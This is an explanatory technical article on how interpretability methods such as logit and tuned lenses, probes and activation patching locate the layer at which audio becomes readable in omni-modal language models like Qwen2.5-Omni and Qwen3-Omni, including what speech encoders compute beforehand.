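# Where audio becomes readable in the layers of an omni-modal language model

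## What is an omni-modal model, and what does it mean for a sound to be resolved in it?

An omni-modal model is a language model that takes text, images or video, and sound as input within one sequence, and answers in text or sometimes in speech. Much of the research on how such models handle sound internally uses two open models from Alibaba's Qwen Team, Qwen2.5-Omni (March 2025) and Qwen3-Omni (September 2025). The team has since released a successor, Qwen3.5-Omni. Each model has a stack of a few dozen layers at its core. A sound enters the bottom of the stack as rows of numbers with no obvious meaning and, if the model answers well, comes out at the top as a word. The question of where audio resolves is how far up the stack that change happens. The answer depends on what "resolved" means and on how much another network has processed the sound before it reaches the stack.

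### From the waveform to the answer

Suppose a model receives a four-second clip in which a dog barks while a man says "the train leaves at noon", followed by a typed question asking which animal is in the recording. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the route such a clip takes.

The software first resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second, which makes 64,000 numbers. It then computes a mel-spectrogram, a table of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands, using a 25-millisecond window that advances 10 milliseconds at a time. The clip is now about 400 columns of 128 numbers. When the dog and the man make sound at the same time, the energy from both is in the same columns.

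The audio encoder, a separate network, then turns the spectrogram into feature vectors, one for roughly every 40 milliseconds, so about 100 for the clip. The Qwen Team started this encoder from Whisper-large-v3, a speech recogniser by OpenAI. Whisper's encoder has 32 layers of its own, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026), a paper on adapting Whisper to other kinds of sound. A small network called the adapter then converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can take as input.

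The result is about 100 vectors, each the same length as the vectors that represent text tokens (words or pieces of words). Each vector takes up one place in the input sequence, called an audio position. The positions have no labels to show which contain the dog and which contain the word "noon". Most spoken words last longer than the 40 milliseconds that one position covers, so they spread over several positions, some of which also contain barking.

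The sequence then goes through the decoder, the language model's stack of layers, which the Qwen Team calls the Thinker. (Another network, the Talker, produces speech output and is not involved in what follows.) After the last layer, an output projection takes the vector at the final input position, called the answer position, and turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The answer begins with the highest-scoring token, for example "dog".

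The order of training affects where we should expect a sound's meaning to appear in the model. The Qwen Team first froze the language model and trained the adapters, then the encoders, so these parts had to turn sound into a form that an unchanged text model could use. The team then unfroze all the parameters and continued training on data that included 300 billion tokens of audio, which allowed the language model to adjust to sound too.

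### What a layer does to a position

The vector that the model holds at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer computes two contributions and adds them to it. In the notation of Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, condensed here into one line, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

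where $a$ comes from attention, which brings in material from other positions, and $f$ from a feed-forward network, which works on this position alone. Applying the rule over and over gives the state after the last layer $L$ as a plain sum:

$$h_i^{L} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}\right)$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so a layer can cancel something an earlier one wrote only by adding the opposite. Because every layer writes into the same space, a vector from an intermediate layer has the right shape for the output projection, which is normally applied only to the last layer's vector. Researchers can therefore read intermediate layers as words.

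Attention is the one step in which positions exchange information. From each hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value, and the match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ decides how much of the value at $j$ flows into $i$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \ge j \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

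Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. The mask $M$ makes the attention causal. Its entries of minus infinity become weights of exactly zero, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

Suppose the clip fills positions 11 to 110 and the question starts at 111. Position 60 then gives zero attention weight to every word of the question at every layer. The question cannot affect it indirectly either, because none of the positions that feed into it has had access to the question. The hidden states at the audio positions are therefore the same whatever the question is, apart from rounding. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* when they read words off the audio positions of Qwen3-Omni, because the answer options come after the sound and cannot influence those positions. The answer position comes last and can draw on all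 earlier positions.

Causal order in the decoder keeps an audio position from drawing on later positions, but the encoder of Qwen2.5-Omni attends in both directions within two-second blocks. The vector for the moment at 1.2 seconds may therefore already carry traces of a bark at 1.8 seconds. Causal order also doesn't block information that comes before the sound. When the input is a video with a soundtrack, Qwen2.5-Omni splits both into two-second chunks and puts the pictures of each chunk before its audio, so an audio position can draw on a picture of a cat, for example.

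### Three ways into the decoder

Qwen3-Omni also uses an encoder and a decoder, but different ones. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder trained from scratch, with about 0.6 billion parameters, that produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds of audio. The example clip therefore shrinks to 50 positions, each covering twice as much sound as before.

Interleaved speech language models are a useful comparison, although they are not omni-modal because they handle speech and text but no images. A speech network such as HuBERT computes features from the audio, and a further step replaces each feature vector with one item from a fixed list of discrete speech units. These units share a single vocabulary with the text tokens, and the training sequences switch between the two mid-sentence. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi,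 2026) gives an example in which "the monkey climbed" appears as text, followed by a run of numbered speech units and then "tree" as text. The model learns to predict whichever kind of token comes next, so its output projection covers both. If two sounds are assigned the same unit, the difference between them is lost before the first decoder layer.

The third way uses no encoder. Gemma-4 12B, an open model from Google DeepMind, cuts the 16 kHz waveform into 40-millisecond pieces of 640 samples each and projects them straight into the language model's input space (Gemma Team, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the projection as a single linear map from 640 numbers to 3,840. This design is unusual even within the Gemma 4 family, whose two smallest models keep an audio encoder of 305 million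 parameters with twelve attention-based layers. Unlike Qwen, Gemma-4 12B places text first, then images, then audio, so a question in the text is available to the audio positions from the first layer on.

Layer 10 is a different stage of processing in each design. By the end of the tenth decoder layer in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the version with about seven billion parameters, a sound has also passed through 32 encoder layers and an adapter. In Gemma-4 12B, it has passed through one matrix multiplication and ten layers. In a speech language model, it has passed through the network that produced the features, the step that reduced them to a list of units, and ten layers. If layer 10 of Gemma-4 12B corresponds to any part of Qwen2.5-Omni, that part is most likely inside the encoder. Harwath and colleagues argue that Gemma's first dozen layers do an encoder's job.

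### Decodable, readable, used

A bark is *decodable* at a layer if some method, such as a classifier trained for the purpose, can recover it from the hidden states there. To test this, one collects hidden states from many clips, some with barking and some without, trains a linear classifier on them, and tries it on new clips. If it does better than chance, the information is present. This is a weak requirement, because the output of a good encoder probably meets it before the decoder processes anything, and the classifier can rely on a direction in the vector space that the model itself doesn't use.

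*Readable* is a stricter standard than decodable by a classifier. The word for the sound has to be recoverable through the model's own vocabulary or its own representations of text. For a dog's bark, either "dog" ranks at or near the top when the output projection is applied early to the hidden state, or the hidden states closest to it are those of the written word. Sternberg and colleagues point out that a trained classifier can succeed where the early projection fails because the projection shows only what already lies along the directions the output layer uses for its tokens, whereas the classifier learns its own directions. At some low layer, a classifier might therefore separate barking clips from the rest almost perfectly while the top-ranked token at every audio position is a comma.

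A sound is *used* if an intervention on its hidden states changes the answer. To test this, researchers can replace the vectors at the audio positions with those from a clip without a dog, or block later positions from attending to the audio positions, and check whether the model still answers "dog".

The example clip shows that a sound can be resolved in the first sense but not the third. We can run it through Qwen2.5-Omni twice, asking about the animal in one run and when the train leaves in the other. The audio comes before the question both times, so the hidden states at the audio positions are the same at every layer. Any classifier that finds the bark in one run finds it in the other with the same score, and the early projection gives the same words. But the correct answer to the second question is "noon", and erasing the bark should not change it. Because the bark is equally decodable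 in both runs but its use differs, no measurement of the audio positions alone can establish that the model uses a sound.

An irrelevant bark is a harmless case, but Selvakumar and colleagues report that the model can also leave out a sound the task calls for. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni videos with swapped soundtracks and asked it to describe what it saw and heard. A language-model judge scored the words that the early projection yielded at the audio positions at 61.4% for capturing the real sounds, and the written descriptions at 23%. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because the first score measures recall and the second also deducts points for invented sounds. Still, they found cases in which the right sound was readable inside the model but missing from the description.

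A layer can also strongly affect the answer before any words are readable in it, so "used" is not simply a stricter grade of "readable". All the information about the sound that reaches the answer has to pass through the vectors that enter the first decoder layer, and overwriting them would change the answer even if no word is readable there.

### Converting layers to depth

A smaller model can have more layers than a larger one. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has 28 layers, while Qwen2.5-Omni-3B has 36, numbered 0 to 35. *OmniDrop* (2026), a paper on discarding superfluous audio and video tokens, shows attention at layer 31 of the 3B model, but the 7B model has no layer 31. To compare depths across models, researchers usually divide the layer's number by the number of decoder layers and give the result as a percentage.

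| Model | How sound enters | Sound per audio position | Decoder layers | Depth of layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | encoder trained from scratch | 80 ms | 48 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | encoder started from Whisper | 40 ms | 28 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | encoder started from Whisper | 40 ms | 36 | 28% |
| Gemma-4 12B | one linear projection | 40 ms | 48 | 21% |

The label 30B-A3B means 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Fan and colleagues concentrate on layers 17 to 38 of Qwen3-Omni's 48 layers, or 35% to 79% of the model's depth. The same stretch of a 28-layer decoder runs from about layer 10 to layer 22.

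The conversion to percentage depth is rough. Some researchers count layers from zero and others from one, which shifts a result by two to four percentage points in these models. A more serious problem is that the percentage leaves out the encoder. Counting the 32 Whisper layers as part of the stack would make layer 10 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B number 42 of 60 and raise its depth from 36% to 70%. A gap of five percentage points between two models therefore means little.

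Two studies differ widely on how deep in the model a sound becomes readable. Selvakumar and colleagues find that words for sounds emerge mainly in the last five layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, starting about 86% of the way through the layers. Fan and colleagues find that the sound begins to show in the words read from Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B at about 12%.

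## How can one measure the layer at which sound becomes readable?

The figures of 86% and 12% come from the same basic method, the logit lens, which applies the model's output projection at earlier layers. This produces a ranked list of tokens for every position at every layer, and researchers then have to decide what in those lists counts as a readable sound. Selvakumar and colleagues, who report the 86% figure, looked for words that name the sound. Fan and colleagues report 12% as the depth from which the model ranks the correct answer first among four options more often with the real recording than with silence. So the studies differ in both what they measured and the model they used.

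### The logit lens

For the hidden state $h_i^{l}$ at position $i$ after layer $l$, the logit lens computes

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_i^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{l})\right)$$

In Qwen3-Omni, the hidden state $h_i^l$ is a list of 2,048 numbers. Norm is the model's final normalisation step, which brings the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. $W_U$ is the output projection, with one row for each of the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary. A token scores highly if its row points in roughly the same direction as the hidden state. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so researchers can work with ranks, where rank 1 is the top token. Fan and colleagues prefer ranks because the scale of the scores varies from layer to layer.

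At the last layer this formula gives the model's actual output. At an earlier layer it leaves out everything that the remaining layers would have added. The full computation is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_i^{l} + \sum_{m=l+1}^{L}(a_i^{m} + f_i^{m})\Big)\right)$$

and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as setting the sum to zero. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, makes the same point by saying that the lens treats all the later layers as the identity, as if they passed the vector on unchanged.

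The logit lens can miss information that a layer represents in a different direction from the one the unembedding matrix $W_U$ reads. For example, suppose a model has only two coordinates, and the row of $W_U$ for "dog" is (1, 0). Layer 6 represents a bark as (0, 1), and layer 20 adds (1, −1) whenever it receives that vector, which gives (1, 0). The lens scores "dog" at zero after layer 6, although the state there already determines the answer. A classifier trained on layer 6 would easily detect the bark.

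Readings from early layers are also noisy. Belrose and colleagues give two reasons, based on text models. First, if the later layers' contributions are far from zero on average, an early state lacks that shift and differs from what the output projection normally receives. Second, a few coordinates vary far more than the rest and are unevenly distributed across layers, so they can distort the scores at some depths. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

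The lens also favours some tokens whatever the input. Belrose and colleagues averaged its output over many texts and compared the result with the last layer's average output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

### Two corrected lenses

Belrose and colleagues' correction, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer:

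$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_i^{l} + b_l)\right)$$

The vector makes up for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Training adjusts both so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible, without external labels. In the Pythia models, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth tested.

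Choosing a target for a tuned lens is a problem with audio. Training normally scores a language model only on the tokens it should produce, so its final output at an audio position need not be a sensible prediction. A tuned lens fitted to those positions might learn to reproduce a nearly meaningless output.

The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method, has a different target. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give it as

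$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_{t}^{l}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_i^{l})\right)$$

The derivative describes how a small change in a hidden state at position $t$ would alter the final states at that position and all later ones. Averaging it over positions and prompts gives one matrix per layer. The lens therefore shows which words a state tends to promote at its own position or later. That suits audio better in principle, because a bark at position 60 mainly affects a word the model produces much later.

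The average is a linear approximation to a non-linear process. Yan and colleagues show that it equals the best linear fit only if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution. In Qwen3-8B, they measured the errors caused by non-linearity and by non-Gaussian hidden states. Both grew with distance from the last layer, which they say explains why the lens fails in early layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An onset at 12% would be outside that range. Researchers also fit these lenses on text. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that yield to a majority, reports fitting one for a Gemma model on 100 sequences from Wikipedia. It is an open question whether an average fitted on text holds at audio positions.

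A test on images shows how much the choice of lens can matter. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports how much more often "dog" outranked "cat" on parts of pictures that show a dog than on parts that show a cat. With the Jacobian lens, this difference was positive from the first layer. With the logit lens, applied to the same hidden states, it was weak and unstable until about layer 50, and up to about layer 45 "dog" outranked "cat" even on cats in pictures without a dog. In models built on Qwen, however, the logit lens gave the stronger signal, late in the stack, so the Jacobian lens may not always make a word readable at an earlier layer.

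### Comparing a sound with written words

The latent lens does without the output projection. It compares a hidden state with states that the same model produces when it reads text:

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}$$

where $r$ is the stored state of a written word in a sentence. The words with the highest similarity are the reading. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, developed the method for images and stored states from 2.99 million picture captions. For part of a building, one nearest neighbour was "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest words described the patch. Over 15 vision-language models, 68% of image positions passed, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Many of the positions where the logit lens finds nothing are therefore readable by another route, at least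 for images.

The method has two versions, which can give different onset layers. Krojer and colleagues search stored text states from eight layers at once, and found that image states from the input and early layers most resembled text states from the middle layers. Sternberg and colleagues average all occurrences of a word at a given layer and compare speech only with text from the same layer. A sound at layer 2 that resembles text at layer 12 would count as readable in the first version but might be missed in the second.

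A nearest neighbour always exists, however distant, so researchers still need a threshold or a judge to decide whether it counts as a match. The result also depends on which words the stored text contains. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026), which compares several lenses on images, reports that a small fraction of the matches were whitespace tokens with high similarity but no meaning.

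### Probes and similarity measures

A linear probe is a classifier that learns its own output projection, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. Probes can also test for properties that the model has no single word for, such as pitch. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on the embedding output and on each of the 48 layers of Gemma-4 12B. They used the same examples and train-test split at every layer, so a difference between layers could not come from an easier sample.

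A probe that reads thousands of coordinates can fit accidents of its training data. Rahul and colleagues therefore trained a second probe at every layer on randomly shuffled labels. After shuffling, a clip's label no longer depends on whether it contains barking or quiet, so the second probe has nothing real to learn. Its score on new clips is the baseline that the first probe has to exceed.

Shuffling doesn't remove a confound. If the barking clips are louder than the others, a probe can beat its shuffled control just by detecting loudness. The remedy is to compare cases that share the confound. Rahul and colleagues tested whether the start of a word is decodable. Because a new word usually also brings a new speech sound, they added a test that compared word starts with changes of speech sound inside a word.

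They also report the range of layers that reach at least 95% of the best score, because the highest point of a nearly flat curve can move several layers by chance.

Similarity measures compare whole sets of hidden states. Take $n$ words, each both spoken and written, and put the spoken states in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the written states in the rows of $Y$, after subtracting the mean of each column. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is

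$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{T}X \rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{T}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is high when words that are close together in speech are also close together in writing. PWCCA (projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis) finds pairs of directions, one in each set, along which the two are most strongly correlated. It then averages the correlations $\rho_k$:

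$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k \rho_k}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

with a weight $\alpha_k$ for how much of $X$ each direction accounts for.

CKA and PWCCA measure whether two sets of states have a similar arrangement. This could be useful evidence for a shared representation, but it doesn't identify individual sounds or show whether a word is readable. If we apply the same rotation to all the spoken states, CKA does not change, but the spoken "dog" may now point at the row for "umbrella". A few coordinates with very large variance can also dominate CKA. PWCCA needs many more examples than coordinates, because with too few it finds near-perfect correlations in pure noise.

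### Tests of use

The methods so far only observe the model, whereas testing whether it uses the information requires intervening in it. One such test, activation patching, takes three runs. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains them with two landmarks. In the source run, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the model predicts "Paris". In the target run, the prompt is about the Colosseum and the model predicts "Rome". The third run repeats the target run but replaces the state at one layer and position with the one from the source run. If the prediction changes to "Paris", that state carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

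For audio, the source can be a run with the real recording and the target a run in which the researchers have set the spectrogram to zero. Fan and colleagues do this with clips that the model answers correctly only when it has the sound, and copy the states at the audio positions for a band of layers. The usual measure is the share of the lost score that comes back:

$$R = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{zeroed}}}{z_{\text{real}} - z_{\text{zeroed}}}$$

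where $z$ is the lead of the right answer over a wrong one before softmax.

The layer at which a patch works is easy to misread. If we patch every audio position after layer 10, those positions then have the same states as in the real run, and all later layers can use them. If the right answer returns, the model must still be able to pick up the sound after layer 10, but layer 10 itself may have contributed nothing. If a patch after layer 40 fails, the model probably took what it needed from the audio positions earlier. Fan and colleagues therefore say that their patches localise only coarsely.

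Attention knockout tests the transfer more directly. To block attention from text to audio in layers 10 to 14, for example, a researcher changes $M_{ij}$ in the causal mask $M$ from zero to $-\infty$ in those layers wherever $i$ is a question or answer position and $j$ is an audio position. If accuracy falls, but doesn't fall with the same block in layers 20 to 24, the text positions probably receive the audio information in the lower range. However, attention weights must sum to one, so the block shifts weight from the audio to other positions, and this alone may disturb the answer. Blocking an equal number of irrelevant positions gives an estimate of that damage. A narrow block can also leave accuracy intact because the layers above or below it transfer the same information.

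Compensation is also a problem for layer deletion, in which the researcher replaces a layer's output with its input. A large loss shows that the model depends on the layer, but if the loss is small, other layers may just be taking over.

### How the scoring rule moves the layer

For example, a bark might cover four audio positions, A to D, in a model with 28 layers. The table gives invented ranks for the token "dog" under the logit lens.

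| Layer | A | B | C | D | Best rank | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41,000 | 8,200 | 60,500 | 35,300 | 8,200 | 36,250 |
| 8 | 22,000 | 7 | 31,000 | 18,993 | 7 | 18,000 |
| 12 | 9,400 | 3 | 12,600 | 5,997 | 3 | 7,000 |
| 16 | 2,100 | 1 | 3,800 | 899 | 1 | 1,700 |
| 20 | 160 | 1 | 420 | 19 | 1 | 150 |
| 24 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 28 | 350 | 40 | 900 | 110 | 40 | 350 |

The bark becomes readable at layer 8 (29% of depth) if "dog" has to be in the top 10 at any position, at layer 16 (57%) if it has to be the top token at any position, and at layer 24 (86%) if the mean rank has to be 10 or better. Changing the scoring rule alone moves the onset by more than half the depth of the model. We therefore can't compare the percentages from the two Qwen-Omni studies until we know what each study counts as readable, although this doesn't prove that scoring explains their disagreement.

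Fan and colleagues take the best rank across positions because a sound may leave a readable trace at only a few of them, and a mean would hide it. At layer 16, for example, position B has rank 1, but the mean rank is 1,700. However, a low mean is much less likely to occur by chance than a low best rank.

Sternberg and colleagues also use a cumulative score. Once a spoken word is readable anywhere in its span at one layer, the score counts it at every later layer too, so the score never falls from one layer to the next. In the table, it would still count "dog" at layer 28, where the word has dropped out of the top 10. They therefore report layer-by-layer scores as well.

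A closed list of answers makes the task much easier. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) take the most probable label from a set, such as nine animals, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. For a clip of a dog, "dog" is correct even at rank 18,000 if the other eight animals rank lower. They score each layer by the share of clips it labels correctly, and count only layers that exceed chance by a fifth. With nine labels, chance is 11.1% and the threshold is 13.3%. The "critical layer" is the average of the layer numbers that count, weighted by how far each layer's score exceeds the threshold. If only layers 9 to 32 passed the threshold, all with the same score, the critical layer would be 20.5, although the sound was recognisable at layer 9.

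Another complication is that some words take several tokens. Lincroft and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B splits "Colosseum" into four. Researchers usually look only for a word's first token, which other words may share. Fan and colleagues limit their main test to clips where the answer's first token differs from that of every other option.

### How often a random word passes

Taking the best rank over many positions and layers gives every word many chances. Fan and colleagues search layers 17 to 38, which is 22 layers, and their real recordings have about 48 audio positions on average. That makes 1,056 cells. If a token's rank were uniformly random in each cell and the cells were independent, the probability that it reached the top 10 at least once would be

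$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{152{,}064}\right)^{1056} \approx 0.067$$

With a top-10 cutoff, about 7% of arbitrary tokens would count as readable in any given short clip. The figure is 0.7% for the top 1 and 50% for the top 100. A 30-second clip in Qwen3-Omni has 375 positions, which raises the top-10 figure to 42%. Accepting any of four tokens for the same idea, such as "dog", "dogs" and two translations, raises the short clip's top-10 figure from 7% to 24%.

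The cells are not independent, because each layer starts from the vector the previous layer produced. A chance hit at layer 20 will probably recur at layer 21. The expected number of hits stays the same, but they cluster, so fewer random tokens pass, and those that do can look stable across layers. A word that persists over several layers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Ranks are also not uniform, which matters more. Hidden states at different positions share a large component, and a token whose row in $W_U$ points along it scores well almost anywhere. Frequent tokens tend to benefit, because a high score for them is a reasonable guess when little else is known. If a frequent word is in the top 10 in one cell out of a thousand, about 15 times the uniform rate, it has a 65% chance of at least one hit over 1,056 cells, so the word "music" could appear to be readable in most clips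 that contain no music.

### Controls

The simplest check is to search for words unrelated to the clip. Fan and colleagues searched ten clips for placebo words such as "banana", "umbrella" and "tuesday". These filled 0.12% of the cells, against 1% to 34% for the true answers. The one visible exception was "trumpet" on a recording of a whip, which they attribute to a real resemblance between the sounds. This makes it unlikely that the search would find just any word. But "banana" is a rarer word than "music", so it probably has a lower false-positive rate.

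Sternberg and colleagues correct for this by comparing each spoken word with 20 others from the same frequency band in a large text collection, scored in the same way. *Silent Dissent* scores a word by how often it reaches the top 100, minus how often a control word does. But frequency in text is only a stand-in for the lens's bias, so it is better, where possible, to look for the same word in clips that lack the sound. Fan and colleagues found the Chinese word for music at rank 1 in 30% of music clips and 6% of the others. The 6% is a direct estimate of how often the word reaches rank 1 for some other reason.

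The waveform swap applies the same idea to whole questions. Fan and colleagues keep the question and answer options fixed, and replace the recording with silence or another clip of the same category. If the correct option ranks just as well without its sound, the sound did not cause its high rank. At the audio positions, the silent run more likely measures the lens's preference for some option words over others than the prior over the printed options that Fan and colleagues describe, because the options come after the audio. The control works under either interpretation, because that preference is present in both runs.

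Silence removes all sound, so a difference from it might reflect only that the model received some sound. A mismatched clip from the same category is a stricter control, and perhaps too strict if it happens to contain a similar sound. Fan and colleagues' silent inputs also have fewer audio positions than the real ones, and the best rank over fewer cells is worse on average even if nothing else changes. With half the positions, the 7% above would be 3.4%. Fan and colleagues therefore also rely on the mismatched clips, which average 44 positions against 48 for the real inputs. Silence of the same length as the recording would avoid this problem.

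In Gemma-4 12B, text comes before the sound, so a swap is not enough to isolate the audio. Rahul and colleagues therefore gave the model only the recording.

Repeating the measurement on an untrained model shows how much of a result comes from the method. With random weights throughout, the logit lens should find the right word no more often than chance. A probe may do much better, because random layers can preserve much of their input. In an omni-modal model, randomising only the decoder and keeping the trained encoder would be more informative. Anything a probe could still decode would then not depend on the decoder's training. Sternberg and colleagues use a related control, training a model on speech and text from random weights. This tests whether readable words depend on earlier training as a text model, but not what a probe could recover from an untrained model.

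## How much has the audio encoder worked out before the language model begins?

An encoder that has already recognised the word "noon" leaves the language model much less to do than one that passes on only pitch and loudness. The oldest evidence on how much encoders work out comes from speech encoders with no language model attached.

### From sound to words in self-supervised encoders

A self-supervised encoder learns from recordings without transcripts by identifying hidden stretches of each recording from the surrounding sound. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) examined 12-layer and 24-layer versions of one such encoder, wav2vec 2.0. They compared its hidden states with spectrogram features, labels for phones (single speech sounds) and words, and GloVe vectors, which represent a word's meaning through the words that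 occur near it in text.

The lowest layers corresponded most closely to the spectrogram. In the 12-layer version, phone information was strongest around layers 6 and 7, and similarity to GloVe peaked at layers 7 and 8. In a 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours of speech, word identity was about equally strong from layer 12 to layer 18, while similarity to GloVe peaked more narrowly, at layers 14 to 16. The layers therefore progress from acoustic detail through phones and words to meaning, although these stages overlap heavily. Above the peak, the hidden states become more like the input again. Pasad and colleagues attribute this to the training task, in which the encoder has to distinguish the real masked stretch of audio from decoys.

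The reversal matters for omni-modal models because the adapter works on the encoder's final output. With plain wav2vec 2.0, that output would be closer to raw sound than the middle layers are. But Pasad and colleagues found no reversal in versions trained further on transcripts, and layers 19 to 24 of the larger model contained more information about word identity than they had before that training. Whisper was also trained on transcripts, so its top layers probably resemble those of the retrained versions.

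The training target also affects which layers hold the most phone and word information. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the comparison to eleven encoders. In HuBERT and the related model WavLM, which learn to predict discrete units derived from an intermediate layer, phone and word information peaked in higher layers than in wav2vec 2.0. In an untrained network with the same architecture, the hidden states changed little from layer to layer, so the pattern across layers comes from training.

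Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, then measured pronunciation, grammar and meaning separately in ten encoders. Pronunciation peaked in lower layers than the other two in every encoder, but in the 12-layer models the same layers were best for both grammar and meaning. In the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0, grammar and meaning correlated best with layers 8 to 11, whereas the earlier comparison with GloVe had placed the peak for meaning at layers 14 to 16. Changing the measure of meaning therefore moved the peak by about a fifth of the model's layers.

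*Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) later qualified the claim about meaning. It compared near-homophones, such as "dog" and "dig", with synonyms, such as "dog" and "puppy". Synonyms were closer together than random pairs, but near-homophones were closer still in every layer of every encoder tested. Distances between words therefore mostly reflect how they sound, even where meaning is easiest to detect.

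Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, object that a similarity computed over all coordinates can hide information held in a few of them. They also point out that a probe can identify the word "cat" from hidden states that contain its sounds one by one, even if the encoder doesn't represent the word as a unit. They therefore subtracted from each hidden state whatever a linear model could predict from the phoneme at that moment. In layer 9 of HuBERT, this cut the accuracy of a phoneme probe from 86% to 28%, where always guessing the most common phoneme would score 11.6%. Word accuracy followed the same curve across layers as before the subtraction, peaking at somewhat over 90% in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0.

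Subtracting sequences of three phonemes lowered accuracy more, but in the upper-middle layers it stayed well above the guessing baselines even for words of six phonemes. This is decent evidence that these layers represent words as units, though Huo and Dunbar note that it doesn't show how much of the words' meaning is represented too. The accuracies may also be somewhat inflated, because if frames from the same utterance of a word were in both the training and test sets, the probe could have recognised the utterance instead of the word.

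### Whisper's encoder, read through a decoder

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues studied Whisper-large-v3 in *Beyond Transcription* (2025). The Qwen Team used this speech recogniser as the starting point for Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder. It has 32 encoder layers and 32 text decoder layers. They also studied Qwen2-Audio, an earlier Qwen model that joins a Whisper encoder to a language model.

Their Encoder Lens skips the upper part of the encoder. It takes the hidden states of all frames after encoder layer $l$, written $H^{l}$, applies the encoder's final normalisation, and passes the result to the decoder as if it were the finished output:

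$$\mathrm{text}^{l} = \mathrm{Decoder}\left(\mathrm{norm}(H^{l})\right)$$

The decoder then writes a transcript for each encoder layer. Without the normalisation step, it struggled to produce coherent text.

Glazer and colleagues ran this on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Up to about layer 22, Whisper mostly wrote nothing or isolated punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes wrote a fluent sentence that began like the recording but then departed from it. In one recording, the speaker says "Yes, I need repose" and then talks about a tiring day, but from layer 26 the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27, it started to get stuck repeating itself, which happened in about 60% of the samples. Only layers 31 and 32 gave clean transcripts.

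Some of the middle outputs reflect what was said. In another recording, the speaker complains about dust and would like to see what "this lovely furniture" looks like without it. From layer 26, at 81% of the encoder's depth, the decoder wrote "I'd like to see what this looks like." Those words come from the middle of the sentence, so the hidden states at that layer already carried several of them in a usable form.

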